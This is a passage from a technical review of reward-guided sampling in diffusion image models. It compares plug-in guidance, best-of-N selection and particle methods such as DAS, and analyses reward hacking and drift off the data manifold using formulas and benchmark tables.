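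Smaller steps do not remove the bias, since the formulas already describe the limit of infinitely small steps. Finite steps can add a separate error. *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (2026) analyzes DPS on tasks with a nearly rigid constraint, where the strength of each guidance update is inversely proportional to the step size, so no step size makes the sampler stable near the constraint.

### Distant modes

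A mode is a separate cluster of probable images, such as images of ducks facing left rather than right. Exact guidance can move a sample from a poor mode to a distant, better one, because $h_t$ gives so much weight to rare, high-reward outcomes. The plug-in estimate uses the reward only at the images drawn to compute it, and these mostly lie in the mode where the noisy image is already likely to end up. A distant mode that never appears among the draws has no influence on the estimate, however high its reward.

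Dandapanthula and Boffi make this precise with a distribution that has two well-separated humps of equal size, one over the positive numbers and one over the negative. The reward is $R$ points lower for negative numbers. Under exact tilting, the share of positive samples is $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$, which is 99.3% when $\lambda R = 5$. Under plug-in guidance, the share is exactly half for every finite $k$, and it was 50.2% in a simulation with one sample. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, gives a share of $1 - 2^{-n}$, or 99.6% for $n = 8$.

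The reward in this example has zero gradient everywhere except at the step, so no method that relies on that gradient, including plug-in guidance, could succeed. When they replaced the step with a smooth bump, plug-in guidance did shift samples towards the correct hump. Takakura and colleagues ran a similar test with an estimator that weights the drawn samples by their rewards instead of differentiating the reward. This estimator did pick up a signal from the step but still sometimes steered samples to the wrong hump, so a limited number of draws can cause this error even without a vanishing gradient.

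The clean-image estimate also handles multiple modes poorly. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) illustrates this with eight clusters arranged in a ring. At high noise, the estimate falls in the centre, where the model puts almost no probability. At moderate noise, two clusters remain possible and the estimate falls near the wrong one. If the target is a rare kind of image, the early estimates almost never resemble it, so the sampler wrongly treats its probability as zero.

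A test on a checkerboard is more realistic because the base model is a trained network, though the exact target is still known. The data fill 18 squares evenly, the reward is a smooth bump near the centre, and $\lambda$ is 10. Dandapanthula and Boffi drew 5,000 samples by each method and measured a total variance of 0.457 for the exact tilt, 1.930 for the one-sample version and 1.397 for the eight-sample version. Plug-in guidance leaves too much variance here, rather than too little, because samples stay in squares far from the bump. Using eight samples instead of one removed about a third of the excess.

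In a text-to-image model, the starting noise largely determines which mode an image belongs to. One test used a prompt describing a desert diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward came from a vision-language model asked whether the image clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". Over 20 images, the mean probability of "yes" was 0.781 without guidance and 0.626 with one-sample guidance. Keeping the best of 16 raised it to about 0.90 with or without guidance. One-sample guidance thus lowered the reward it was meant to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the guided images as reward hacking, but hacking should raise the measured reward. The results support choosing among starting seeds as a better way to get a legible sign.

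### The tests on FLUX.1

The main image experiments used FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, at 512 by 512 pixels. The sampler applied guidance in only five of its 28 steps. It sampled possible finished images with a Diamond map, a network that turns a noisy image into a random finished one in a few steps.

With the blueness reward and a prompt for an artist by candlelight, one-sample guidance produced flat blue images that lost the artist and the candles. The damped version was also very blue but kept the artist and the warm light. With a prompt for a fox in a sweater, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of the fur, while damping turned the sweater and the background blue and left the fox orange.

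Ordinary guidance had removed the welder from the picture. With damping, the welder stayed, and the masked-brightness reward, which favours a bright circle at the top right, was still high. This is the most informative of the colour and brightness cases because it suggests that a high reward did not require removing the subject.

The other cases used ImageReward, a learned model of human preference. Damping restored the split scene that ordinary guidance had dropped from the picture of the miner. In another case, the prompt asked for a dull, washed-out Indian market, but ImageReward scored the result against a prompt for a vibrant one. Ordinary guidance brightened the lamps and left everything else faded, whereas damping improved the whole scene more evenly. In the third case, the prompt asked for an archaeologist brushing old paper talismans. The guided images looked unnatural or had no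 visible brush, but so did the unguided ones, so guidance is unlikely to have caused the fault.

These results are chiefly qualitative. Dandapanthula and Boffi generated four images per condition and report no human ratings or held-out rewards for them. The guidance scales also differ between methods. For the welder, the fox, the archaeologist and the miner, one-sample and damped guidance both used $\lambda = 100$, but the eight-sample version used 50. For the artist and the market, one-sample guidance used 50 and damped guidance used 100. Damping preserved more of the scene at an equal or higher nominal scale, which counts in its favour. However, its schedule also lowers that scale in the early steps, and without measured rewards it is unclear whether damping also reduced the reward.

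Takakura and colleagues provide some numerical support. They compared plain steepest guidance, which follows the average reward, with a regularized version that also penalizes departure from the base distribution. For the blueness reward, the regularized version gave a better trade-off between blueness and ImageReward, their proxy for how well the picture matched the prompt. How the sampler balances reward against the base distribution therefore measurably affects the results, even when the reward is a fixed formula.

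### Where the Gaussian theory stops

The closed-form results cover Gaussians and Gaussian mixtures, mostly with quadratic rewards, which Dandapanthula and Boffi list as a limitation. They found the same pattern in simulations with a two-peaked reward, unequal clusters and clusters stretched in different directions, but all of these simulations were two-dimensional.

The quadratic theory does not cover blueness, because its formula is linear in the pixel values. Takakura and colleagues show that for a linear reward on a Gaussian, the plug-in estimate has no bias, even with one sample. Every draw has the same reward gradient, so averaging over more draws changes nothing. The flat blue pictures could still result from plug-in bias, because real images are not Gaussian and FLUX.1 generates a compressed code that a decoder turns into pixels, but the worked example does not establish that. A linear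 reward also has no peak, and exact tilting by it moves a Gaussian's mean by an amount proportional to $\lambda$. At a large enough $\lambda$, very blue pictures may therefore be correct samples from the tilted distribution.

The FLUX.1 program also rescales each guidance gradient to length 1 for numerical stability. When a Gaussian has the same variance in every direction, the one-sample push for the quadratic reward points in exactly the right direction but is too long. Rescaling discards that length, so the error in the worked example cannot occur in the same form in the image experiments. Dandapanthula and Boffi observed that rescaling acts like slight damping.

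The formulas also assume a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the finished sample is independent of the starting noise. This requires infinite noise at the very start, so practical samplers use milder schedules, which cause the opposite error, moving the mean too little and leaving too much variance. The general formula shows how much this can offset the overshoot. If the starting noise and the finished value have a correlation of 0.5, the one-sample version at $x = 1$ moves the mean 0.68 of the way to the peak, almost exactly the correct two thirds, but the variance is still too small, at 22% of the original instead of 33%. Under a realistic schedule, then, the loss of variety may be a more dependable prediction than the overshoot.

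Overshooting a reward's peak is also different from finding an invisible adversarial pattern. In the Gaussian example, the reward is correct everywhere, and the sampler overshoots only because it follows the reward too strongly. The formulas predict that this bias is greatest along the directions in which images vary most, such as overall colour, brightness and layout. Where the data vary little, the two versions almost agree, and where the data do not vary, $v = 0$, so $x = 0$ and neither version moves the sample. That fits a blue wash or a missing welder much better than it fits fine pixel noise, which an accurate denoiser would filter out in either version. Plug-in bias can still make an adversarial weakness worse by pushing the sample harder than $\lambda$ specifies, but the weakness has to come from the reward model or the denoiser.

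Blueness is a poor proxy for beauty. The formula gives no credit for including an artist, and orange fur lowers the score, so a sampler that removes both is optimizing the reward as written. The ImageReward cases avoid this objection because people's choices shaped that reward, but it is a neural network whose gradients may be fragile. None of the FLUX.1 cases combines a sensible reward with a gradient known to be reliable.

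### The difficulty of exact tilting

To separate plug-in bias from a bad reward, one would compare guided images with samples from the exact tilted distribution. For linear rewards this is possible in principle. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, show that tilting by $e^{b\cdot x}$ requires only the base score at a shifted input:

$$\nabla\log \tilde p_\sigma(x) = \frac{b}{\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}} + \nabla\log p_\sigma\Big(x + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}}\,b\Big),$$

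where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $p_\sigma$ the base distribution at that level. The formula assumes a perfect base score. With a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, it would allow a fair test of blueness. If the exactly tilted pictures also lost the artist, the reward would be at fault and not the plug-in estimate.

Quadratic rewards can be much harder. Moitra and colleagues prove that, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm, no algorithm can efficiently sample the tilted distribution for every base model when the reward is a negative quadratic. This holds even if the reward depends on only one direction. Their proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The base model assigns each number to a group at random, and the reward is a large negative multiple of the squared difference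 between the sums. Almost all of the tilted probability then falls on equal splits, if there are any, so an efficient sampler would solve the problem.

The result concerns base models built to be difficult, and it does not exclude an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the reward's coefficients. For a Gaussian base, the same kind of reward has the simple exact answer given above. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient general method, but it does not show that tilting a particular image model is hard.

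Changing the definition of closeness to the base model can make the problem easier. The usual target uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, also consider the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to move. For rewards with a single rounded peak, including the negative quadratics that were hard before, the best solution moves each base sample to a nearby point with a higher reward, which a computer can find efficiently. But this target no longer keeps samples where the base model puts its probability. In their illustration, the base model has humps at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward peaks at 2. The solution moves the hump at −2 to 0, almost three standard deviations from the centre of either original hump.

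## Whether the gradient or the reward itself is at fault

A sampler can use a reward without computing its gradient. The simplest way is best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N images from the base model. If fragile gradients cause the drift, best-of-N selection should largely avoid it. If the reward gives ordinary images the wrong scores, selection should fail too, but more slowly than gradient guidance, because it finds the wrongly scored images only by chance.

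If selection also fails, that would therefore be evidence against the reward, but its success would not show that the gradient is to blame, because selection also avoids the other suspected causes. The candidates come from ordinary noise and unaltered denoising steps, and there is no approximate guidance term that could make a sample overshoot.

### How far selection can go

Selection also cannot move far from the base model. If the base model makes some kind of image with probability $q$, the chance that N candidates include one is at most $Nq$. With N = 100, a one-in-a-million kind of image becomes at most a one-in-10,000 kind. As long as no two candidates tie, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected images and the base model's images is

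$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

whatever the reward. That is about 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000.

The score also rises slowly. If the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 50 images lies on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, noise optimization raised the Aesthetic Score about five times as much as picking the best of 50 images did. On the bell-curve assumption, that gain is about 11 standard deviations, and selection would need roughly $10^{28}$ images to match it. The assumption may well fail that far out, but selection can clearly be too slow to ever reach the same gain in practice. With any practical number of images, selection tests the reward only on images that the base model makes fairly often.

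### Search that overfits its verifier

Even selection can overfit the reward model's biases. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat generation as a search for good starting noise, with the reward model as a "verifier". They call this overfitting "verifier hacking".

They first saw it on ImageNet, where they kept the images that a recognition network, CLIP or DINO, assigned most strongly to the intended class. More search raised the Inception Score, but the images became less varied and eventually collapsed onto a few types. The verifiers score each image separately, and variety does not raise the scores, so this result is weak evidence that they scored any single image wrongly.

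The experiments with text prompts are more informative. Ma and colleagues ran FLUX.1-dev on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, with enough computation for 96 candidates per prompt. They scored the selected images with three reward models and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model, to grade them from 0 to 100 on criteria such as visual quality and how accurately they matched the prompt.

| Selected by | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
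|---|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and Aesthetic Score rates its beauty. Selecting images by either score slightly lowered the other. The decline from selecting by Aesthetic Score was clearer on T2I-CompBench, which checks whether objects have the requested colours, shapes, textures and positions. Five of the six scores fell, including texture accuracy, which dropped from 0.629 to 0.583. Selecting by ImageReward raised all six.

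This is a mild form of reward hacking without a gradient. The Aesthetic Score does not depend on the prompt, so it may have ranked the candidates' beauty correctly and still have been the wrong measure of what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues argue that the selected images stay within the learned distribution because search leaves the model unchanged. That reason is not sufficient, because noise optimization also leaves the model unchanged and can still produce images outside the distribution. However, random search also uses ordinary noise, which makes their conclusion more plausible. The Gemini grades rose with every verifier, which supports it too.

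Ma and colleagues expected that searches that refine the noise in small steps would overfit less, and these searches did preserve more variety on ImageNet. But they did not remove the trade-off on DrawBench. With the Aesthetic Score as verifier, two such methods had CLIPScores of 0.69 and 0.70, and ImageReward fell from 0.97 to 0.96 and 0.95.

### Particle methods and DAS

Particle methods, also known as Sequential Monte Carlo, select during sampling instead of at the end. The sampler carries several noisy images, called particles, and predicts each one's reward from its clean-image estimate. At intervals it copies the promising particles and drops the poor ones. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the base model moves the particles and the reward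 only reweights them. This version doesn't use a gradient, but it can need many particles because most of them may be in low-reward regions before any selection.

DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling) is a particle method by Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*. It might seem a natural test of selection against gradients, but it uses both. At each step, it pushes every particle along the reward gradient by

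$$\delta = \sigma_t^2\,\lambda\,\beta_{t-1}\,\nabla_{x_t} r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random noise in that step and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. The gradual rise, called tempering, keeps the reward's influence small while the clean-image estimates are poor. Kim, Kim and Park say that it also reduces off-manifold guidance in the early steps. DAS then gives each particle the weight

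$$w = \frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\;\exp\!\Big(\lambda\beta_{t-1}\, r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big) - \lambda\beta_t\, r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

and resamples the particles according to these weights. Here $p$ is the probability density of the move under the base model, and $m$ is its density with the push included. The fraction penalizes moves that the base model would seldom make, and the exponential favours moves that raise the predicted reward.

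This filter does not remove every adversarial move. A push $\delta$ lowers the logarithm of the fraction by $\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ on average. If the reward rises as steeply as its gradient predicts, the push adds $\|\delta\|^2/\sigma_t^2$ to the exponent, which is twice that decrease. The reward therefore outweighs the decrease, on average, when it rises by more than half the predicted amount. The filter works against ripples in the reward, where the gradient predicts a gain but the reward barely rises. It lets through a pattern that does raise the score, even if the pattern means nothing to a viewer. Kim, Kim and Park prove that DAS approaches the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, so it can correct the sampler's approximations but not flaws in the reward.

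Kim, Kim and Park tested DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two target rewards, the Aesthetic Score and PickScore. For both targets, they used HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out rewards, which play no part in the optimization. DAS reached target scores similar to or higher than those of two fine-tuning methods, DDPO and AlignProp. Its held-out scores and diversity stayed close to those of three guidance methods, DPS, FreeDoM and Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion, which barely raised the target scores. In their conference slides, they label guidance "under-optimization" and fine-tuning "over-optimization".

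These results count against a simple version of the gradient explanation, because DAS follows the gradients of ordinary reward networks and still maintains its scores on held-out ones. They fit better with the explanation based on the sampler's approximations, which DAS is designed to correct. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison, DAS also did better than MIRA on the Aesthetic Score, without MIRA's penalty on the images. However, held-out networks can miss the same flaws in an image as the target reward does.

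With few particles, DAS may also be far from the exact target. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, point out that the guarantee holds only for infinitely many particles. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of starting noises leads to the high-reward region, their argument implies that the number of particles needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. With fewer particles, the sampler can miss rare high-reward images, which is a defect if the user wants those images but helpful if the reward model scores them wrongly.

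### One reward with several methods

A direct comparison has to hold the reward and the base model fixed. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with ImageReward and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The paper used GenEval accuracy and the CLIP score as held-out measures.

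Two of the compared methods use the reward gradient. Universal Guidance applies it to the image being generated, and DATE applies it to the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. The other methods use only reward values. LiDAR steers towards high-scoring images from a quick preliminary run, and the particle method resamples five times. Best-of-N Guidance (BoNG), the paper's own method, finds the particle with the best clean-image estimate at a few middle steps and pulls the others towards it. The results below are averages over four images per prompt, and diversity is the average distance between images in CLIP's feature space.

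| Method | Reward gradient | ImageReward (target) | CLIP score | GenEval | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | no | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.426 | 0.313 |
| Universal Guidance | yes, on the image | 0.271 | 0.261 | 0.364 | 0.461 |
| DATE | yes, on the text embedding | 0.382 | 0.275 | 0.450 | 0.327 |
| LiDAR | no | 0.394 | 0.278 | 0.473 | 0.280 |
| BoNG | no | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 0.224 |
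| Particle method | no | 0.641 | 0.283 | 0.517 | 0.155 |

Universal Guidance gained the least reward and was the only method to lower the held-out measures. The particle method gained more than twice as much reward and raised GenEval accuracy by nine percentage points. If ImageReward's scores were badly wrong for the images that the base model ordinarily makes, the methods that raised those scores most should have done worst on the held-out measures. These results are good evidence that something about following the gradient in image space is harmful.

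According to the diversity column, Universal Guidance made the four images for each prompt less alike. Collapse onto one favoured style would have made them more alike, and the Gaussian theory of plug-in bias also predicts a loss of variety. The harm therefore looks more like images scattering away from the prompt, although artifacts could also increase the distance between CLIP features.

DATE complicates the case against gradients because it differentiates through the same reward model and denoiser as Universal Guidance, yet it raised both held-out measures along with the reward. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) offers a reason, arguing that pixel space and the compressed latent space of image models are high-dimensional and unstructured, so methods that work there tend to satisfy the reward with "non-semantic noise perturbations".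 Changing the text embedding affects the image only through the model's text conditioning, so it is less likely to produce meaningless patterns. If this is right, the harm depends on what the gradient can change.

A sampler can also drift without using the reward gradient. BoNG, which does not compute this gradient, multiplies its pull towards the best particle by a scale $s$. At $s = 1$, the pull would make a particle's clean-image estimate equal to the best one, and at larger values it aims past the best one along the same line. A point far beyond two plausible images may not be a plausible image. Kim and colleagues found that the CLIP score fell at $s = 10$, which they attributed to off-manifold steering and saturated colours.

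The same paper reports a less favourable result when the target is HPSv3, a newer model of human preference. With the best of four images chosen by HPSv3 in both cases, BoNG raised the HPSv3 score only from 7.287 to 7.306 compared with plain selection, while ImageReward fell from 0.440 to 0.399. The plain selection results still show that the two reward models largely agree about ordinary images, since the average ImageReward of 0.440 compares with about zero for unselected images and 0.742 when ImageReward itself makes the selection.

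### A wrong ranking survives the penalty

Agreement on average does not guarantee a correct ranking of any particular pair of images. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, show what follows from an incorrect one. Their work concerns fine-tuning, which usually includes a penalty for leaving the base model. The ideal result of that training is the same reward-tilted distribution that guidance is meant to sample. For any two images $x^1$ and $x^2$, it gives

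$$\frac{\tilde p(x^1)}{\tilde p(x^2)} = \frac{p(x^1)}{p(x^2)}\;e^{\lambda\,(r(x^1)-r(x^2))}.$$

Suppose the base model makes two images equally often and the reward model scores the worse one 0.5 points higher. At $\lambda = 1$, the worse image appears 1.65 times as often as the better one, and at $\lambda = 10$, 148 times as often. A stronger penalty, which corresponds to a smaller $\lambda$, brings the ratio closer to 1 but never makes the better image more common. The formula for these ratios contains no gradient and assumes a perfect sampler, so the reward alone causes the preference for the worse image.

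The penalty does help when the worse image is rare. If the base model produces the worse image a thousand times less often than the better one, the worse image's reward must be higher by more than $6.9/\lambda$ for it to become the more common of the two. The argument is therefore strongest for hacked images that are not rare under the base model, such as an attractive picture that ignores half the prompt. It is weaker for samples that have left the manifold.

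He and colleagues also show that unnatural images can arise without reward gradients. They rewarded a model for legible text, as scored by a text-recognition program, and trained it with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs only the scores of finished images. When prompted for a storefront with a word written on it, the trained model produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds and visual artifacts. Fine-tuning can produce such images without a reward gradient because each round of training starts from the kind of images that scored well in the last. If each of 30 rounds amounted to keeping the better of two images, the combined effect could resemble choosing the best of a billion.

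This can happen even when the reward is wrong for just some samples. In experiments by He and colleagues, it was enough to apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples that the target reward ranked furthest above where two other reward models ranked them.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, which also concerns fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, tested the penalty during training. When GenEval accuracy was the only reward, the model learned to draw the right objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking at comparable rewards, so it delayed the problem without removing it. Adding a human-preference reward made scenes richer and also delayed the shortcuts, though they could still dominate after enough training. The paper describes these comparisons only in words and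 does not measure how similar the hacking was.

The ratio argument from He and colleagues applies directly to guidance because it describes the distribution that both methods aim for. The finding about delay is less certain to apply, because guidance has no rounds of training over which shifts could build up. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimization in fine-tuning partly to the reward model's "brittle gradient signal" and partly to a training objective that concentrates on a few modes. The second cause doesn't apply to guidance, which leaves the weights unchanged.

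### The experiment that would separate the causes

None of these comparisons controls for how far each method moves from the base model. Universal Guidance may have done worse than the particle method because it used a gradient or because it moved further. Another advantage of selection is that it can pick a good mode directly, as it did with the legible neon sign, while a gradient may never reach one.

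A fair test would use the same reward, base model and prompts for selection and guidance, and compare them at the same divergence from the base model. For selection, the formula above gives the divergence for any N. For a guided sampler that adds noise at each step, the sum of $\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ over the steps, averaged over many runs, is an upper limit on the divergence. An experimenter could lower the guidance scale until this average is 3.6, the divergence for the best of 100 images, and compare the results. People would first judge whether each picture could be a real photograph or a competent artwork, without seeing the prompt. They would then see the prompt and judge whether the picture shows what the user asked for.

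If the guided pictures look less natural than the selected ones at the same distance, the gradient or the way the sampler applies it is at fault. Also running the gradient on the text embedding, at a matched distance, would help separate these two causes. If both sets get equally worse as their scores rise, the reward is at fault. Both sets might also look fine, because a distance of 3.6 is small and the worst failures may lie much further out. Even 10,000 candidates per prompt would extend the comparison only to a distance of 8.2, so a test at the strengths where guidance visibly fails would need a gradient-free particle method with very many particles.

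## Why stronger guidance makes the drift worse

Raising the guidance scale above a setting that works well often ruins images. Exact tilting itself may be part of the reason. Raising λ gives reward more weight relative to naturalness, and the changes that increase reward with the least loss of naturalness may be invisible to people. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes a perfect sampler.

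### An illustration with two directions

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first is its position along the data manifold and represents visible content, such as how white a duck is. The second is its position across the manifold and represents a faint pixel pattern. The base model's images are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 along the manifold and 0.01 across it. The reward rises by 1 per unit along the manifold and by 300 per unit across it.

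Exact tilting by a linear reward moves the mean of a Gaussian and leaves its spread alone. In each direction,

$$\text{shift} = \lambda\,\sigma^2 g, \qquad \text{reward gained} = \lambda\,\sigma^2 g^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $g$ is the reward gradient.

| | Along, λ = 1 | Across, λ = 1 | Along, λ = 2 | Across, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
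| Reward gained | 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 |

At λ = 1, the shift across the manifold is too small to see, but it is three standard deviations and supplies 9 of the 10 units of reward gained. The base model would produce a sample at least that far out on that side about once in 740 draws. Doubling λ doubles the shifts along and across the manifold. The shift across it is then six standard deviations, and the base model would produce a sample at least that far out on that side only about once in a billion draws.

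Tilting favors the pattern because the naturalness penalty measures a change in standard deviations, while a viewer notices the size of the change itself. But a thin direction allows little movement, so the pattern adds much reward only if the reward is very steep there. With these thicknesses, the gradient across the manifold must be more than 100 times as large as the gradient along it before the pattern supplies more than half of the reward. In the earlier 128 by 128 picture, 1,000 of the 49,152 directions are natural variation. If the gradient were spread evenly over all 49,152, it would be only about seven times as large across the manifold as along it, and the pattern would supply about 0.5% of the reward. The example therefore explains how exact tilting could cause drift, but not how often it does.

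### When the visible gains run out

In this example the pattern supplies nine tenths of the reward at every λ. In practice its share should grow with λ, because visible improvements are limited, such as how white a duck can become. Suppose the reward along the manifold is $x - x^2/4$, which starts with the same slope of 1 but peaks at $x = 2$. Tilting then moves the mean along the manifold to $2\lambda/(2+\lambda)$, which never passes the peak, while the shift across the manifold keeps growing with λ.

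| λ | Mean along | Mean across | Visible share of reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.30 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 1.88 | 0.90 | 0.5% |

At λ = 30, the pattern is nearly as large as the ordinary variation in visible content, so a viewer would notice it as noise or odd texture. The same drift can therefore raise the reward invisibly at low λ and visibly damage the image at high λ. A real reward cannot keep rising at 300 per unit, though. On a scale from 1 to 10, a predictor's score can rise by at most nine points, and once the pattern has produced that gain, a higher λ moves the sample little further.

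### The cost of a raw gradient

If the manifold had no thickness, $\sigma^2$ across it would be zero, and so would the shift in that direction, no matter how steep the reward. Guo and colleagues' subspace argument covers this case. If the manifold has some thickness, passing this linear reward's gradient through a perfect denoiser produces the same shifts as exact tilting, so the drift in the example comes from the reward, not the sampler.

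A sampler that adds the raw gradient at every step, without regard to the manifold's shape, does far worse. For Gaussian data, a perfect denoiser and very small steps, the shift becomes

$$\lambda\,\sigma^2 g\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{S}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $S$ is the variance of the noise from which sampling starts. The extra factor is larger for thinner directions. With $S = 100$ and λ = 1, the mean moves 4.6 units along the manifold and 0.41 across it, which is 41 standard deviations instead of three. This formula is for a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. A deterministic sampler pulls straying samples back only half as strongly, and its mean ends up about 30 units across the manifold, or 3,000 standard deviations.

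### Faces with added wrinkles

In *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction*, Farahbakhsh, Kunde and colleagues (2025) varied the guidance scale on a task with a known right answer. They degraded photographs of faces, for instance by blanking out a box, and used a diffusion model to reconstruct them. The reward came from AdaFace, a face-recognition network, and measured how closely the reconstructed face matched a second photograph of the same person. To isolate the effect of the gradient, they kept the noise fixed while changing the scale, and repeated this for four random seeds.

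The gradient mostly added fine detail, such as wrinkles and skin texture. The overall structure of the face depended on the starting noise and hardly changed. They used a scale of 1.6 to make the effect easier to see, and reported that scales this high introduce artifacts. High scales also often lowered PSNR, which measures pixel-by-pixel agreement with the original photograph, and SSIM, which compares local structure. With DPS as the base sampler, a scale of about 0.5 gave the best balance. In their main experiment on filling in a missing box of the image, reward guidance cut the identity distance from 0.739 to 0.475 while PSNR and SSIM barely moved. AdaFace computed both the reward and this distance, so part of the gain may be specific to AdaFace.

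Farahbakhsh and colleagues link the problem to neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. But wrinkles are not obviously an adversarial pattern, since real faces have them and they may help identify a person. PSNR is also a poor measure of drift, because any sharp detail slightly out of place lowers it. In one of their examples, three reconstructions had higher PSNR than a fourth that looked more like the person. The visible artifacts are better evidence, but they come from example images, and the paper gives no ratings or counts.

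Samplers with fewer steps were more sensitive to the guidance scale. DPS took 1,000 steps. Larger scales quickly led to visible artifacts with DAPS, which took 200 steps, and Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion, which took 100. The suggested reason is that a long denoising process can steer the sample away from adversarial patterns. But these samplers also differ in other ways. Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion can skip the denoiser's derivative and so lose its filtering effect, and the methods define the scale relative to different quantities, so a scale of 1 is not equivalent across them.

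### Learned schedules and the number of steps

Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon (2026), in *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models*, found reward hacking with more steps. They gave each step its own weight instead of choosing one scale by hand, and used gradient descent on 30 training images to find the weights that minimized the guidance loss. In one task, the sampler had to recover a face from a noisy copy at a quarter of the resolution. The loss was the distance between that copy and a shrunken version of the generated face. They then compared each generated face with the true one using LPIPS, a network-based measure of how different two images look.

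With 100 steps, the loss fell throughout training, but LPIPS improved and then got worse. This worsening was weaker at 50 steps and absent at 25 and 10. Penalizing large weights prevented it at 100 steps, but LPIPS on the training images never got as good as the best value reached without the penalty, so stopping training early was another remedy. At 10 and 25 steps, the penalty only reduced quality. The worsening did not occur when the task was to fill in a missing box.

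The loss in these tests is a formula, so a fragile reward network cannot be responsible. But the formula is flawed because the low-resolution copy contains noise. Even the true face has a loss above zero, and a schedule that pushes the loss below that value is fitting the noise. A schedule with 100 adjustable weights can probably fit the noise more closely than one with 10. This would be reward hacking, but it need not move samples off the manifold. Fitting the noise can't be the whole explanation, because the box task had the same level of noise and no turning point.

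The two findings about step count can both hold if the size and number of guidance updates matter separately. With few steps, a high scale makes each update large, and little denoising remains to repair the damage. The learned weights were smaller on average with many steps, but many small updates can follow the loss more accurately to a low value. Similarly, adversarial attacks usually fool a classifier more reliably with many small steps than with one large step.

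Barthakur and colleagues also describe a failure at high guidance scale that does not count as reward hacking. With 10 steps and a constant weight of 0.15, the sampler filled in a plausible but incorrect face. A weight of 2.0 produced saturated, unrealistic artifacts without improving the match to the visible part of the photograph. Since the match did not improve, each step was probably too long and overshot its target.

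### Scores at different scales

Experiments with text-to-image models give more direct evidence about held-out scores. In *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) applied Universal Guidance with ImageReward as the target and checked the results with the CLIP score, HPS (an earlier relative of HPSv2) and GenEval accuracy. The table gives each score without and with guidance.

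| Base model | ImageReward (target) | CLIP score | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 steps | −0.001 → 0.326 | 0.271 → 0.262 | 0.263 → 0.236 | 0.426 → 0.355 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps | −0.125 → 0.201 | 0.269 → 0.259 | 0.270 → 0.236 | 0.423 → 0.344 |
| SDXL, 100 steps | 0.722 → 0.749 | 0.282 → 0.279 | 0.292 → 0.287 | 0.545 → 0.541 |

The target score rose and every held-out score fell in all three settings, though both changes were small on SDXL. Halving the number of steps made little difference, even though the 50-step runs also used a different sampler. Kim and colleagues varied λ and found a clear trade-off between ImageReward and the other scores, and large values of λ produced unnatural images.

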